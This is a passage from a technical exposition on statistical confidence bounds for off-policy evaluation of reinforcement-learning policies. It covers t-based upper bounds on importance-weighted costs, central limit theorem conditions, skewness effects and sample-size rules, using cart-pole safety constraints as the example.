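With 20 trajectories, using the t quantile instead of the normal quantile makes the margin about 5% wider. With 400, it makes the margin about 0.2% wider, so the choice makes almost no difference for off-policy evaluation with hundreds or thousands of trajectories. These percentages are the same whether the data are normal or contain an importance weight of 300, because the t quantile depends only on n and δ.

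The derivation also assumed that all the X's have the same standard deviation. This is usually false when the trajectories come from several logging policies, so T would not have an exact t distribution even if each X were normal.

### Two slips in a published version

The formula in Berducci and Grosu needs two corrections before anyone copies it into code.

First, the paper's text describes the bound as an upper bound on ρ̂, its symbol for the average of the weighted costs. The operator has already computed that average, so the bound should be on ρ, the true expected cost, which is uncertain. The paper's printed inequality does have ρ on the left-hand side.

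The second slip affects the numbers. They compute the average and standard deviation from n trajectories and use the t quantile with n − 1 degrees of freedom, but they divide the standard deviation by √m. The m should be n. It appears to come from a formula in the 2015 policy-improvement algorithm by Thomas and colleagues, where it has a different purpose. While their algorithm searches the training data for a candidate policy, it needs to predict whether each candidate would pass the later safety test on m held-out trajectories. For this it takes the average and standard deviation from the n training trajectories and computes the margin as if there were m of them:

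predicted margin = t(1 − δ, m − 1) × s/√m

Both the square root and the degrees of freedom use m. The result is a forecast, and it becomes an actual confidence bound only when m = n. (Their version is a lower bound on reward, so they subtract the margin.)

Suppose that 100 training trajectories have an average of 0.031 and a standard deviation of 0.24, and that the held-out set has 400 more. The predicted upper bound is 0.0508, so the candidate will probably be a close call. The actual upper bound from the 100 trajectories is 0.0708. An operator who took the mixed formula literally, with m = 400 and n = 100, would get 0.0509 and might mistake it for a valid bound. Its margin is half as wide as it should be, and even with normal data it would fall below the true mean about 20% of the time instead of 5%.

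The choice of letter doesn't matter if it means the same thing throughout. Chittepu and colleagues also write √m, but their formula is correct because m is the actual number of samples and they use m − 1 degrees of freedom.

### Several costs at once

The cart-pole has three safety requirements. For each one, the operator computes a list of weighted costs from the same trajectories and weights, then computes a bound from that list.

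If each bound has a 5% chance of falling below its true cost, the chance that at least one of the three does so can be as high as 15%. The standard correction, which Berducci and Grosu use, is to compute each of the k bounds at level δ/k. The proof is short. Let Aᵢ be the event that the i-th bound falls below the i-th true cost. Count how many of these events occur in a given dataset. If at least one occurs, the count is at least 1, so the probability that at least one occurs cannot exceed the expected count. The expected count is the sum of the separate probabilities. Therefore

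Pr(at least one miss) ≤ Pr(A₁) + … + Pr(Aₖ) ≤ k × δ/k = δ

This inequality is the *union bound*. It does not require the misses to be independent, which matters because the k bounds share their importance weights. A dataset without large weights will tend to make all the bounds too low together. If each bound misses exactly as often as its level allows, then for k = 3 and δ = 0.05 the chance of at least one miss is about 4.9% when the misses are independent and 1.7% when they always coincide.

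The correction makes each individual test stricter. In the worked case, the policy passed with 500 trajectories and a bound of 0.0487. If that cost were one of three, its level would be 0.0167, the t quantile would rise to 2.134, and the bound would be 0.0539. The operator would refuse the policy and would need 726 trajectories with the same average and standard deviation to release it. The margin grows slowly as more costs are added. With 500 trajectories, it is about 57% wider for ten costs than for one, and about twice as wide for a hundred. But the quantiles for that many costs lie far in the tail, where the normal approximation for weighted costs is least reliable.

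The levels can differ as long as they add up to at most δ. An operator who finds one cost much noisier than the others might test it at 0.03 and the other two at 0.01 each. The operator has to fix the levels before anyone looks at the held-out data. UMass Amherst's code takes a separate δ for each requirement.

For the release decision alone, dividing δ by k is stricter than necessary. Suppose the single candidate is unsafe on one requirement because its pole hits the obstacle too often. It can be released only if it passes the obstacle test, and it passes a test at level δ with probability at most δ, whatever happens on the other two. Requiring every test to pass therefore limits the chance of releasing an unsafe policy to δ without any correction. The operator needs δ/k for the stronger claim that all k true costs lie at or below their bounds at the same time. That claim is useful if the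 bounds go into a safety report, or if someone will later compare them with thresholds not yet set.

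## When the central limit theorem justifies the bound

Weighted costs are never normally distributed, so the t bound is always an approximation. The argument for using it relies on the central limit theorem, which describes the average of many independent numbers. *The Practical Scope of the Central Limit Theorem* (Draper and Guo, 2021) traces the theorem from Abraham de Moivre's work on coin-toss probabilities in 1733 to Pierre Simon de Laplace's more general version in 1810.

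Suppose X₁ to Xₙ are independent draws from one distribution with mean μ and a standard deviation σ that is finite and not zero. The theorem says that as n grows, the distribution of

Z = (X̄ − μ) / (σ/√n)

approaches the standard normal distribution, whatever the shape of the distribution of the X's.

The central limit theorem would justify a bound that used the true standard deviation σ, but the t bound uses the sample standard deviation s. The law of large numbers implies that s/σ approaches 1 as n grows. The t statistic is T = Z / (s/σ), and dividing Z by a number close to 1 hardly changes it, so T also approaches the standard normal distribution. The t quantile approaches the normal quantile as well, so the probability that the upper bound falls below the expected cost approaches δ.

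### Three claims about normality

Papers that use the t bound often say that it "assumes normality". This can mean any of three things:

- Each weighted cost is normally distributed. This is always false.
- The average of the weighted costs is nearly normal. This is true when n is large enough.
- The t statistic is nearly normal. This is what the bound needs, because the bound falls below the expected cost exactly when T is less than −t(1 − δ, n − 1).

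In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas and colleagues argue that a t test is appropriate because the average becomes nearly normal. This is correct in the limit, where finite variance is enough to make both the average and T normal. With a finite dataset, T may not be close to normal even when the average is, because T also depends on the sample standard deviation s. A dataset with no large weights, for example, tends to have both a low average and a small s. In *Exact convergence rate and leading term in central limit theorem*, Hall and Wang (2004) derive the largest part of the error in the normal approximation to T and find that it is quite different from the corresponding term for the average. A bell curve of simulated averages therefore does not show that the bound is valid.

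### Which distributions qualify

A finite variance is sufficient for T to become normal, but not necessary. In *When is the Student t-statistic asymptotically standard normal?*, Giné, Götze and Mason (1997) proved that the exact condition is for the distribution of X to lie in the *domain of attraction of the normal law*. This means that, for some constants aₙ and bₙ, (X₁ + … + Xₙ − bₙ)/aₙ approaches a standard normal variable. Every distribution with a finite, nonzero variance qualifies. A few with infinite variance also qualify, such as one in which X exceeds x with probability 1/x² for every x above 1. If the probability falls more slowly, say as 1/x^1.5, the distribution does not qualify.

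Equivalently, the largest squared observation must become a negligible share of the sum of all the squares as the sample grows, a result that Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Hotelling's $T^2$ and the generalized domain of attraction of the normal law*, credit to O'Brien. The weights meet this condition in the earlier example, where the logging policy chooses between A and B by a fair coin and the new policy takes A with probability 0.8, but a single trajectory can still dominate the sum in a sample of 1,000. In 1,000 ten-step trajectories, we expect about one run of ten A's. Its squared weight is about 12,100, which is around 55% of a typical sum of squared weights. In 100,000 trajectories, we expect about 98 such runs, and each contributes about 0.6%.

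Wang and Zhou's theorem covers several means at once. For a single mean, it implies that T² has the right limiting distribution only if X is in the domain of attraction and the value subtracted in T is the mean of X. If the logging policy lacks support for some harmful action, the t statistic centered on the expected cost drifts toward minus infinity, and the miss rate approaches 100% instead of δ.

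The theorem also assumes that all the X's have the same distribution, an assumption that fails when the trajectories come from several logging policies. Jarl Lindeberg's version, from 1920, allows the distributions to differ. Roughly, it requires that the share of the total variance due to rare, extreme values shrink toward zero as the number of trajectories grows. One logging policy that almost never takes the new policy's most likely actions could break this condition, even if data from the other policies would satisfy it.

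### Weighted costs with finitely many actions

Suppose there are finitely many states and actions, the logging policy has full support, no episode lasts longer than T steps, and the total cost has a maximum. The logging policy then has a smallest action probability, p_min, which is positive. Each per-step ratio is at most 1/p_min, so each episode's weight is at most (1/p_min)^T. The weighted cost is therefore bounded and has finite moments of every order, so the central limit theorem applies.

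The limit may be finite only in a formal sense. With p_min = 0.01 and 50 steps, it is 10^100.

If the state is continuous, as on the cart-pole, a policy can give every action a positive probability in every state and still have no positive lower bound p_min, because those probabilities can get arbitrarily close to zero. A logging policy that picks an action uniformly at random 5% of the time does have such a bound.

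The fixed limit on episode length also matters, because without it the variance can be infinite. In the two-action example, the mean squared weight grows by a factor of 1.36 per step. If each step ends the episode with probability 0.2 and there is no time limit, episodes become rarer by a factor of 0.8 with each additional step. Each length's contribution to the overall mean squared weight is then 0.8 × 1.36 = 1.088 times the previous one, so the sum is infinite, even though the average episode lasts only five steps. If failures are equally likely in episodes of every length, the weighted costs also have infinite variance, and T does not become normal. Stopping every episode at step 200 makes the variance finite but still very large.

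### Continuous actions

A policy often draws a continuous action, such as the force on the cart, from a normal (Gaussian) distribution. The variance of the weight can then be infinite after a single step.

Let both policies draw the action a from a normal distribution with mean zero. The logging policy's variance is v_log and the new policy's is v_new. The mean squared weight for one step is

E[w²] = ∫ π_log(a) × [π_new(a) / π_log(a)]² da = ∫ π_new(a)² / π_log(a) da

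The density π_new(a) is proportional to exp(−a²/(2v_new)), and squaring it doubles the exponent. Dividing by π_log(a) adds a²/(2v_log) to the exponent. So

E[w²] = constant × ∫ exp[ −a² × (1/v_new − 1/(2v_log)) ] da

The integral is finite only if the number multiplying −a² is positive, so that the integrand dies away for large a. This requires 1/v_new > 1/(2v_log), or

v_new < 2 × v_log

The new policy's variance must be less than twice the logging policy's. If it is, working out the constant and the integral gives

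E[w²] = 1 / √(r(2 − r)), where r = v_new / v_log

| Variance ratio r | Mean squared weight, one step | Mean squared weight, 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 1.005 | 2.7 |
| 1.5 | 1.155 | about 3 trillion |
| 2 or more | infinite | infinite |

The 200-step column assumes that the ratio is the same at every step. When r is above 1, the new policy sometimes takes extreme actions that the logging policy almost never takes, and the weight on those actions has no upper limit. When r is at most 1, the weight for one step cannot exceed √(v_log/v_new), so all its moments are finite.

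At exactly r = 2, the one-step weight has infinite variance but still lies in the domain of attraction of the normal law, because its truncated second moment grows slowly enough as the cutoff rises. When r > 2, it grows too fast. The finite-variance condition and the exact condition of Giné and colleagues therefore differ only at r = 2.

The condition applies to the weight alone, but the bound uses the weight times the cost. If extreme actions never lead to a cost, the weighted cost can have finite variance even when r is above 2. That would be an odd assumption for a safety test, since extreme forces are the most likely to make the pole fall.

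Policies usually differ in their average action as well. If the new policy's mean action is m away from the logging policy's, E[w²] is multiplied by exp(m²/(2v_log − v_new)), but the condition on the variances stays the same. If the actuator allows only a limited range of forces and both policies draw from normal distributions truncated to that range, the weight is bounded for a fixed m, so its variance is finite.

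Software prints a bound without warning even when the true variance is infinite, because the sample standard deviation s of any dataset is finite. The average also remains unbiased. The operator therefore has to compare the two policies' variances before relying on the bound, which is easy because both are known.

### How fast the error shrinks

The central limit theorem describes a limit and, as Draper and Guo put it, is "silent" on how much data is enough. A *Berry–Esseen bound* limits the error at a given n. Bentkus and Götze (1996), in *The Berry-Esseen bound for student's statistic*, proved one for T. If X has a finite third moment, then for every x

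|Pr(T ≤ x) − Φ(x)| ≤ C × E|X − μ|³ / (σ³√n)

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most x, and C is a constant that does not depend on the distribution or on n. The classical error bound for the average has the same form, with a different constant. The error limit and the confidence bound's margin both shrink as 1/√n.

The ratio E|X − μ|³/σ³ measures how large a distribution's extreme deviations are relative to its standard deviation. Suppose again that 5% of episodes fail at a cost of 1, whatever the actions. The ratio would be about 4.2 if the operator ran the new policy directly, but it is about 67 for the importance-weighted costs in the ten-step, two-action example. The operator therefore needs about 260 times as many logged trajectories as direct runs to get the same error limit. Reweighting multiplied the variance by only 23 in this example, so it slows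 the approach to normality much more than it reduces precision.

With 1,000 of these trajectories, the right-hand side is about 2.1 × C. An error in a probability cannot exceed 1, so the result is uninformative unless C is below about 0.47. If C were 1, an error limit of 0.01 would require 45 million trajectories, compared with about 170,000 direct runs. These are worst-case figures for any distribution with the same ratio, and the actual error may be far smaller. Even so, the theorem gives no useful guarantee at the sample sizes an operator is likely to have.

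The limit is also on the absolute error. An error of 0.01 might be tolerable when δ is 0.05, but it could raise the miss rate to eleven times δ when δ is 0.001.

For Gaussian actions, the same calculation with the weight cubed shows that the third moment of the weight is finite only if v_new is less than 1.5 times v_log. If v_new is between 1.5 and 2 times v_log, the central limit theorem still applies, but this error limit does not. Hall and Wang analyze such cases without assuming a finite third moment, and in their proof part of the leading error comes from the single largest observation. For weighted costs, that observation is usually a failure with an exceptionally large weight.

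### Why no sample size is always enough

Owen collects several rules for when n is large enough. The most common is 30, and one author suggests that 10 may be enough if mild skewness in the average is acceptable. Another author wanted each one-sided error to be within 0.0025 of 0.025 and found that the t interval needs at least 4,815 observations from an exponential distribution, which is only moderately skewed. Owen notes that there is no sharp point at which n becomes large enough.

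No sample size is large enough for every distribution. The central limit theorem gives only *pointwise* convergence, meaning that the error goes to zero as n grows for a fixed distribution. A universal sample size would require *uniform* convergence, in which a single n makes the error small for every distribution.

Suppose that in a one-step problem, action B always causes a failure and action A never does. The new policy takes B 10% of the time, so its expected cost is 0.10. The logging policy takes B with probability q, so each logged B has a weighted cost of 0.1/q and each logged A has a weighted cost of 0.

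If q = 0.002, a dataset of 1,000 trajectories contains no B's about 13.5% of the time. The upper bound is then zero and the policy passes. With the same q and δ = 0.05, the miss rate falls to about 6.6% at 10,000 trajectories and 5.2% at a million, approaching δ as the central limit theorem implies. But if q is two in a million, a million trajectories again contain no B's about 13.5% of the time. For any n, a small enough q brings the miss rate as close to 100% as we like. All of these logging policies have full support, and the central limit theorem holds for each of them.

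Without reweighting, a fixed threshold would give some protection against samples with too few failures. If the threshold is 0.05 and costs are 0 or 1, an unsafe policy fails in more than 5% of its own episodes, so 1,000 direct runs will almost certainly contain dozens of failures. In reweighted logged data, however, an expected cost of 0.10 can depend entirely on records that almost never occur.

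*On the T-test* (Novak, 2020) proves that uniform convergence fails even for bounded distributions with mean 0 and variance 1. For any n above 3 and any cutoff, some such distribution gives the normal tail probability a relative error that approaches at least 25% as n grows. Student's distribution gives the same limit. The worst relative error grows without bound as the cutoff moves further into the tail, and dividing δ among many separate costs moves the cutoff in that direction.

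Novak also derives the limit of T when an event's probability shrinks in proportion to 1/n, as in the example with B. The number of events is then approximately Poisson, and T approaches a function of that count instead of a normal variable. If λ is the expected number of events, the limit is infinite with probability e^(−λ), the chance that the dataset contains no events. With λ = 2, this is the 13.5% above.

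A learning system tests a series of candidate policies, and the distribution of weighted costs changes with each one because each has its own weights. A sample large enough for the central limit theorem to give a good approximation for one candidate may therefore be too small for the next. As data accumulate, the learner may also move further from the logging policy, making the weights more extreme even as n grows.

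Changing the episode length has the same effect. In the two-action example with a 5% failure rate, each extra step raises the Bentkus–Götze ratio by about 31%. Going from 10 steps to 20 multiplies the data needed for the same error limit by about 226. If the operator doubles both the episode length and the number of trajectories, the error limit gets worse.

The Bentkus and Götze result gives uniform convergence over any set of distributions whose ratio stays below a known number. An operator who could cap the ratio in advance could therefore choose a large enough n. Estimating the cap from the data is unreliable, because the ratio depends mostly on the largest weights, which a small dataset is likely to lack.

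### Why no exact bound works for every distribution

No formula can remove this difficulty without further assumptions. Bahadur and Savage proved this in 1956, in a theorem that Owen describes. The theorem applies to a family of distributions if each has a finite mean, every real number is the mean of some distribution in the family, and mixing any two members gives another member. If a method produces a set that contains the true mean with probability at least 1 − α for every distribution in the family, then the set also contains any given real number with probability at least 1 − α, so it gives the user no information about the mean.

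A very rare event can change the mean while almost never appearing in the data. Suppose weighted costs have a mean of 0.03, and we add an outcome with a weighted cost of one million that occurs once in ten million trajectories. The mean rises to 0.13. Only about one in 10,000 datasets of 1,000 trajectories contains the new outcome, so the data are nearly always the same with or without it. A bound that is valid in both cases must therefore usually be at least 0.13, even when the true mean is 0.03. We can repeat the argument with larger and rarer outcomes, so an upper bound that is valid for every distribution must be infinite with probability at least 1 − δ.

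Weighted costs cannot be negative, so they don't fit the family exactly, but the argument for upper bounds still holds because it uses only large positive values. The argument does not work for lower bounds, because a rare nonnegative outcome cannot pull the mean down much. The concentration inequality that Thomas and colleagues use for rewards relies on this. It caps large weighted returns at a chosen limit. Capping can only lower the mean, so a lower bound on the capped mean is also a lower bound on the true mean. The same step would make an upper bound on cost too low.

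Owen writes that an honest interval is possible if we know limits on the data or know that its distribution is symmetric. Weighted costs are far from symmetric. They may have a known maximum, which allows other upper bounds, but when the maximum is in the billions, the resulting bound can be too high to use. Owen concludes that without either kind of knowledge, we must rely on approximate intervals, usually based on the central limit theorem.

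### The "semi-safe" defense

In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas and colleagues openly accept the approximation. They call an algorithm "safe" only if its guarantee rests on the single assumption that the environment is a *partially observable Markov decision process*, a Markov decision process with unchanging dynamics in which the policy may see only part of the state. They use "semi-safe" for algorithms that also assume the average is normally distributed.

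They defend the normality assumption on the grounds that the assumption of an unchanging environment is often false too. If the environment is changing, they argue, the error from assuming normality may be minor in comparison. An operator who insists on an exact bound would then need extra data and still not have an exact guarantee.

In *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, Thomas and colleagues make a similar case and introduce the term "quasi-Seldonian" for algorithms that meet their safety constraints using approximate bounds. They concede that t-based limits "are not real confidence bounds", but point out that bounds valid for every distribution may need an impractical amount of data, and that approximate bounds are common in science, including high-risk medical research. They ask researchers to state their false assumptions clearly and to keep the probability of an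 unsafe result at or near δ.

The t test's record in medicine is only weak evidence that it works for off-policy evaluation. A typical trial averages outcomes measured on its own patients, while off-policy evaluation averages costs multiplied by a product of many probability ratios, which can produce extreme values.

The argument from a changing environment is reasonable for advertising, where visitors' preferences change, but it does not apply to a simulated cart-pole, whose program fixes its dynamics. For the cart-pole, the normal approximation is the only false assumption. Even when the environment changes, the resulting error does not justify ignoring the error from the normal approximation, because the two can add up.

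Suppose the estimate is normally distributed with a standard error of 0.01, so the bound's margin is about 1.645 standard errors and its miss rate is 5%. If a change in the environment raises the expected cost by 0.01 between recording and deployment, the bound falls below the new value about 26% of the time. Now suppose skewness effectively shrinks the margin to 1.28 standard errors. The miss rate is then 10% if the environment stays the same and about 39% if the cost also rises by 0.01. Skewness alone adds 5 percentage points and the change in the environment alone adds 21, but together they add 34.

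More data reduces only one of these errors. Four times as many trajectories would make the t statistic closer to normal, but they would also halve the standard error. The same 0.01 rise in cost would then equal two standard errors, and even an exactly normal estimate would give a bound below the new cost about 64% of the time. Collecting those trajectories also takes longer, which gives the environment more time to change.

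## Why skewed costs make the upper bound too low, and how to check

The *skewness* of a distribution, written γ, is its third central moment divided by the cube of its standard deviation. It is zero for a symmetric distribution and positive when the long tail is on the right, as it usually is for weighted costs. For normal data, the average X̄ and the sample standard deviation s are independent, but with a long right tail, the same rare large values raise both. A dataset with too few of these values has a low average and a narrow margin, both of which lower the upper bound.

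### A low average with a narrow margin

In the two-action example, a run of ten A's has a weight of 110 and occurs on average once in 1,024 logged trajectories. Suppose every trajectory costs 1, so that each weighted cost equals the weight and the true expected cost is 1. The next table describes typical datasets of 1,000 trajectories, grouped by how many of these runs they contain.

| Runs of ten A's | Share of datasets | Average | s | 95% upper bound |
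|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.6% | 0.89 | 3.0 | 1.05 |
| 1 | 36.8% | 1.00 | 4.6 | 1.24 |
| 2 | 18.0% | 1.11 | 5.7 | 1.41 |

The true standard deviation is 4.5. When the dataset has no run of ten A's, the average is about 11% too low and the margin is about a third too narrow. The typical bound is then only just above 1, so even a mild shortage of runs with nine A's brings it below 1. Nearly all the misses come from datasets with no run of ten A's. When there are two such runs, the average is too high and the margin is too wide, so the bound is much higher than it needs to be, but this doesn't offset the misses in other datasets.

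*What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (Hesterberg, 2014) explains that a few very large observations are evidence of a long tail, which the sample may under-represent. The interval should therefore extend further toward large values, although an analyst may be inclined to discount those observations and move it toward the smaller ones. In Hesterberg's example, estimates of the mean follow a gamma distribution with a skewness of 2/3. A correct 95% upper limit is 2.75 standard errors above the estimate, while the normal and t methods put it at about 1.64.

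More data does not weaken the correlation between the average and s. In large samples, the correlation between X̄ and s² is about γ/√(κ − 1), where κ is the fourth central moment divided by σ⁴, and this does not depend on n. It is 0.71 for exponential data and 0.85 for the ten-step weights. The bound improves with n only because s varies less around σ, which leaves less variation in s to correlate with the average.

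With long trajectories, the bound can be too low in almost every dataset. Doroudi, Thomas and Brunskill, in *Importance Sampling for Fair Policy Selection*, simulated a problem in which each episode is a chain of either 2 or 80 steps, with equal probability. The logging policy chose between two actions at random, each half the time, and one of the new policies had a 99% chance of taking the action that pays off in the long chain. Its median score was 39.52 when they ran it directly and 0.010 when they estimated it by importance sampling. The long chains added almost nothing to the estimate, because the logging policy almost never produced the action sequences that the new policy would. If the scores had been costs, 1,000 logged trajectories would typically have given a 95% upper bound of about 0.011.

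### How large the error is

We can work out the size of the error from the statistic T = Z/(s/σ), where Z is the average in standardized form. When s is close to σ, dividing by s/σ is nearly the same as multiplying by 1 − (s²/σ² − 1)/2, so

T ≈ Z − Z × (s²/σ² − 1)/2

Z has mean zero and its covariance with s²/σ² is γ/√n, so the mean of T is about −γ/(2√n). Hesterberg also gives the third central moment of T as about −2γ/√n, which is twice the skewness of Z with the opposite sign. The t statistic is therefore skewed left when the costs are skewed right.

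An *Edgeworth expansion* adjusts the normal distribution for small departures of this kind. If a statistic has a small mean m, a variance close to 1 and a small third central moment k, then

Pr(T ≤ x) ≈ Φ(x) − mφ(x) − k(x² − 1)φ(x)/6

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and φ is its density. Substituting m = −γ/(2√n) and k = −2γ/√n gives

Pr(T ≤ x) ≈ Φ(x) + γ(2x² + 1)φ(x)/(6√n)

The upper bound falls below the expected cost when T is less than −z, where z is the 1 − δ quantile. (With hundreds of trajectories, the t and normal quantiles are practically equal.) Its miss rate is therefore about

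δ + γ(2z² + 1)φ(z)/(6√n)

A lower bound misses when T is greater than z, and the same expansion gives

δ − γ(2z² + 1)φ(z)/(6√n)

At δ = 0.05, z is 1.645 and the extra term is about 0.110γ/√n. For the ten-step weights, γ is about 15.5, so with 1,000 trajectories the upper bound misses roughly 10% of the time instead of 5%.

The error comes from estimating σ. If the operator knew σ and used it in the margin, the miss rate would be about δ − 0.029γ/√n, slightly below the nominal level, because an average of right-skewed costs has a short left tail. Using s instead reverses the sign of the error and makes it nearly four times as large.

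Splitting δ among several costs makes the problem worse, because each bound then uses a stricter level. The next table lists the extra term for stricter levels and the number of trajectories needed to keep the miss rate at most a fifth above its nominal value (at most 6% when δ is 5%).

| δ | Extra miss probability | Trajectories needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.110γ/√n | 121γ² |
| 0.0167 (0.05 split three ways) | 0.069γ/√n | 434γ² |
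| 0.01 | 0.053γ/√n | 690γ² |
| 0.001 | 0.011γ/√n | 3,180γ² |

The extra term shrinks as δ does, but more slowly, so it is a growing share of the permitted error.

Hall and Wang prove that this term is the leading correction whenever the third moment is finite. The remaining error shrinks faster than 1/√n if the distribution also satisfies *Cramér's condition*, which roughly means that it is not concentrated on separate points. Without that condition, they guarantee only a remainder of order 1/√n, the same order as the correction. Weighted costs that can take only finitely many values fail the condition, which includes every problem with finitely many states, actions and possible costs and a limit on episode length. For such data, the formula gives the direction and rough size of the error, but it can be well off for a particular n.

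### A cautious lower bound and a risky upper bound

The best-known test of the t bound in this field used a lower bound. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas and colleagues drew samples from a gamma distribution with shape 2 and scale 50, whose upper tail they considered similar to that of importance-weighted returns. They computed 95% lower bounds on its mean for sample sizes from 20 to 2,000, with 100,000 trials each. The t bound's error rate began below 5% and approached 5% as the samples grew, while a bound from a concentration inequality had an error rate of zero.

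This gamma distribution has a skewness of √2, or about 1.41. The formula reproduces the pattern they found and gives the corresponding figures for an upper bound.

| Sample size | Lower bound's miss rate | Upper bound's miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.5% | 8.5% |
| 200 | 3.9% | 6.1% |
| 2,000 | 4.7% | 5.3% |

Both columns contain calculated values, which are rough at n = 20. Thomas and colleagues did not test an upper bound, so their experiment is no evidence that the t bound is conservative for costs. They also warned that even the lower bound's error rate could exceed the permitted level for some distributions.

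In Hesterberg's simulations on exponential data without importance weights, the t interval was too low more often than it should have been and too high less often. For a sample of 1,664 telephone line repair times from a regulatory case involving Verizon, he estimates that a 95% t interval is too low 3.5% of the time, against a nominal 2.5%. This is 39% above the nominal rate, and reducing the excess to 10% would take about 16 times as many observations.

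The gamma distribution also understates how skewed weighted costs can be, since its skewness is less than a tenth of that of the ten-step weights. If only 5% of the ten-step trajectories end in a failure, regardless of the actions taken, γ rises to about 67. With 1,000 trajectories, the formula gives a miss rate of 28% for the upper bound and less than zero for the lower bound. A negative probability means that the approximation has broken down, but it still correctly indicates that the lower bound will hardly ever miss.

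An analyst who reuses code written for rewards and changes the sign of the margin will therefore turn a cautious method into a risky one. Whether the bound is cautious depends on which way the averaged quantity is skewed. The reversed estimate described earlier applies the weights to 1 − G, so its long tail is on the left and the t upper bound becomes cautious.

### How many trajectories are enough

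Setting 0.110γ/√n to 0.01 gives the condition for a miss rate of at most 6% when δ is 0.05:

n ≥ 121γ²

The next table applies it to several cases. In the Gaussian rows, both policies draw each action from a normal distribution with mean zero, and the ratio is the new policy's variance divided by the logging policy's.

| Data | γ | Trajectories needed |
|---|---|---|
| Gamma distribution with shape 2 | 1.4 | 240 |
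| Exponential distribution | 2 | 490 |
| Two actions, 10 steps, every trajectory costs 1 | 15.5 | 29,000 |
| Two actions, 10 steps, 5% of trajectories cost 1 | 67 | 550,000 |
| Two actions, 20 steps, every trajectory costs 1 | 227 | 6.3 million |
| Gaussian actions, ratio 1.1, 200 steps, every trajectory costs 1 | 8.6 | 9,000 |
| Gaussian actions, ratio 1.2, 200 steps, every trajectory costs 1 | 5,000 | 3 billion |

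The two Gaussian rows show that in long episodes, raising the new policy's variance from 10% to 20% above the logging policy's changes the required dataset from large to impossibly large. The largest figures are only order-of-magnitude estimates, because the terms that the expansion leaves out may also matter when the tails are this heavy.

Skewness tends to be worst for the policies that are most important to stop. In the earlier one-step example, B always causes a failure, A never does, and the new policy takes B 10% of the time. If the logging policy takes B half the time, each logged failure has a weighted cost of 0.2, and γ is zero because failures and successes are equally common. If the logging policy takes B 1% of the time, γ is 9.8 and the condition n ≥ 121γ² requires about 12,000 trajectories. At 0.1%, γ is 31.6 and the requirement is about 121,000. Each of the last two datasets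 would contain about 120 failures, because for rare failures with equal weights the condition amounts to collecting about that many.

The stricter rule mentioned earlier, under which a 95% t interval needs 4,815 observations from an exponential distribution, comes from Hesterberg. That number is from simulations, and he reports that his formula gives 4,578. However, the formula contains the factor 10/α, and with α = 0.05, the value that the rest of the formula requires, it gives only about 1,145. The reported 4,578 corresponds to a tolerance of 0.0025, a tenth of the error allowed on one side, so the factor should be corrected to 20/α before the formula is applied to other data. For the ten-step weights, the corrected rule requires about 275,000 trajectories.

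A more lenient rule, which Owen attributes to Boos and Hughes-Oliver, is n ≥ (5.66γ)², or about 32γ². It is meant to give a two-sided 95% interval that contains the true mean at least 94% of the time. This is the wrong target for a safety test, because extra misses on one side are largely offset by fewer misses on the other. At n = 32γ², the expansion predicts that the interval will be too low about 4% of the time and too high about 1% of the time, which adds up to the nominal 5%. A one-sided 95% upper bound at the same n would be too low about 6.9% of the time. Owen also reports that Kohavi and colleagues needed at least 114,000 observations for some highly skewed e-commerce data, even without importance weights.

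All these rules require γ, which the operator usually has to estimate from the same data, and the estimate is least reliable when the sample is too small.

### When the dataset contains no failures

Suppose violations occur in 0.1% of logged trajectories. Each has a cost of 1 and a weight of 50, so the new policy's expected cost is 0.05. A dataset of 1,000 trajectories has a 36.8% chance of containing no violations, in which case the upper bound is zero and the policy passes at any threshold. With exactly one violation, the average is 0.05 and the bound is 0.132, so any dataset with at least one violation gives a valid bound. The bound therefore falls below the expected cost 36.8% of the time.

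With a skewness of 31.6, the Edgeworth formula gives a miss rate of only 16%. A smooth correction to a bell curve cannot describe a statistic that depends on whether the dataset contains zero, one or two rare events. The comparison at larger sample sizes also shows this.

| Trajectories | Expected violations | Miss rate from the formula | Actual miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 16.0% | 36.8% |
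| 2,000 | 2 | 12.8% | 13.5% |
| 3,000 | 3 | 11.4% | 19.9% |
| 5,000 | 5 | 9.9% | 12.5% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 8.5% | 6.7% |

The actual miss rate does not fall steadily as the number of trajectories grows. With 2,645 trajectories, a dataset with one violation gives a bound just above 0.05. With 2,646, the bound is just below 0.05, so the miss rate rises from about 7% to about 26%. A continuous distribution would not produce such a jump, which is why Cramér's condition matters in practice. An operator who planned the sample size from the formula alone could end up on either side of the jump.

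In work on safe exploration, *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (Zuo, Stradi and colleagues, 2026) treats the same problem as a limit on every possible method. The paper studies learners that observe costs between 0 and 1 while acting, without importance weights, and compares two cost distributions. In the safe one, the cost is always the same number, slightly below the threshold. In the unsafe one, the cost is usually that number but occasionally 1, which raises the mean above the threshold. Until a cost of 1 appears, the two distributions produce identical data with zero variance.

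Suppose the threshold is 0.05. The safe action always has a cost of 0.04, while the unsafe action has a cost of 0.04 except for a 2.1% chance of 1, so its mean cost is 0.06. Two observations of 0.04 give a sample standard deviation of 0 and a t bound of 0.04, so the action passes. The unsafe action would pass this way about 96% of the time. Zuo and colleagues prove that if a rule certifies every unsafe distribution with probability at most δ, it certifies the safe one within n observations with probability at most δ/(1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the chance of the high cost. At δ = 0.05, a rule therefore needs at least 138 observations to certify the safe action 90% of the time.

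The proof uses only the fact that the two distributions usually produce the same data, so it also applies to larger costs. If a weighted cost could be as high as 50, a roughly 0.04% chance of that cost would raise the mean from 0.04 to 0.06, and the same calculation requires about 7,200 observations. Zuo and colleagues therefore leave the observed variance out of the cost limits in their algorithm, but use it for rewards, where a wrong estimate harms performance instead of safety.

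### Checks on the data, and what they miss

Several simple calculations can show that the bound is unreliable, but most describe only the values in the dataset, and the bound fails because of values missing from it. The typical results below are for the ten-step weights, with 1,000 trajectories and a cost of 1 each.

| | No run of ten A's | One run | Two runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average weight | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.11 |
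| Effective sample size | 81 | 46 | 36 |
| Largest weight's share of the sum of squares | 8% | 55% | 36% |
| Sample skewness | 7.1 | 15.5 | 14.7 |

The first column is where nearly all the misses occur, yet on every row but the first it looks the healthiest.

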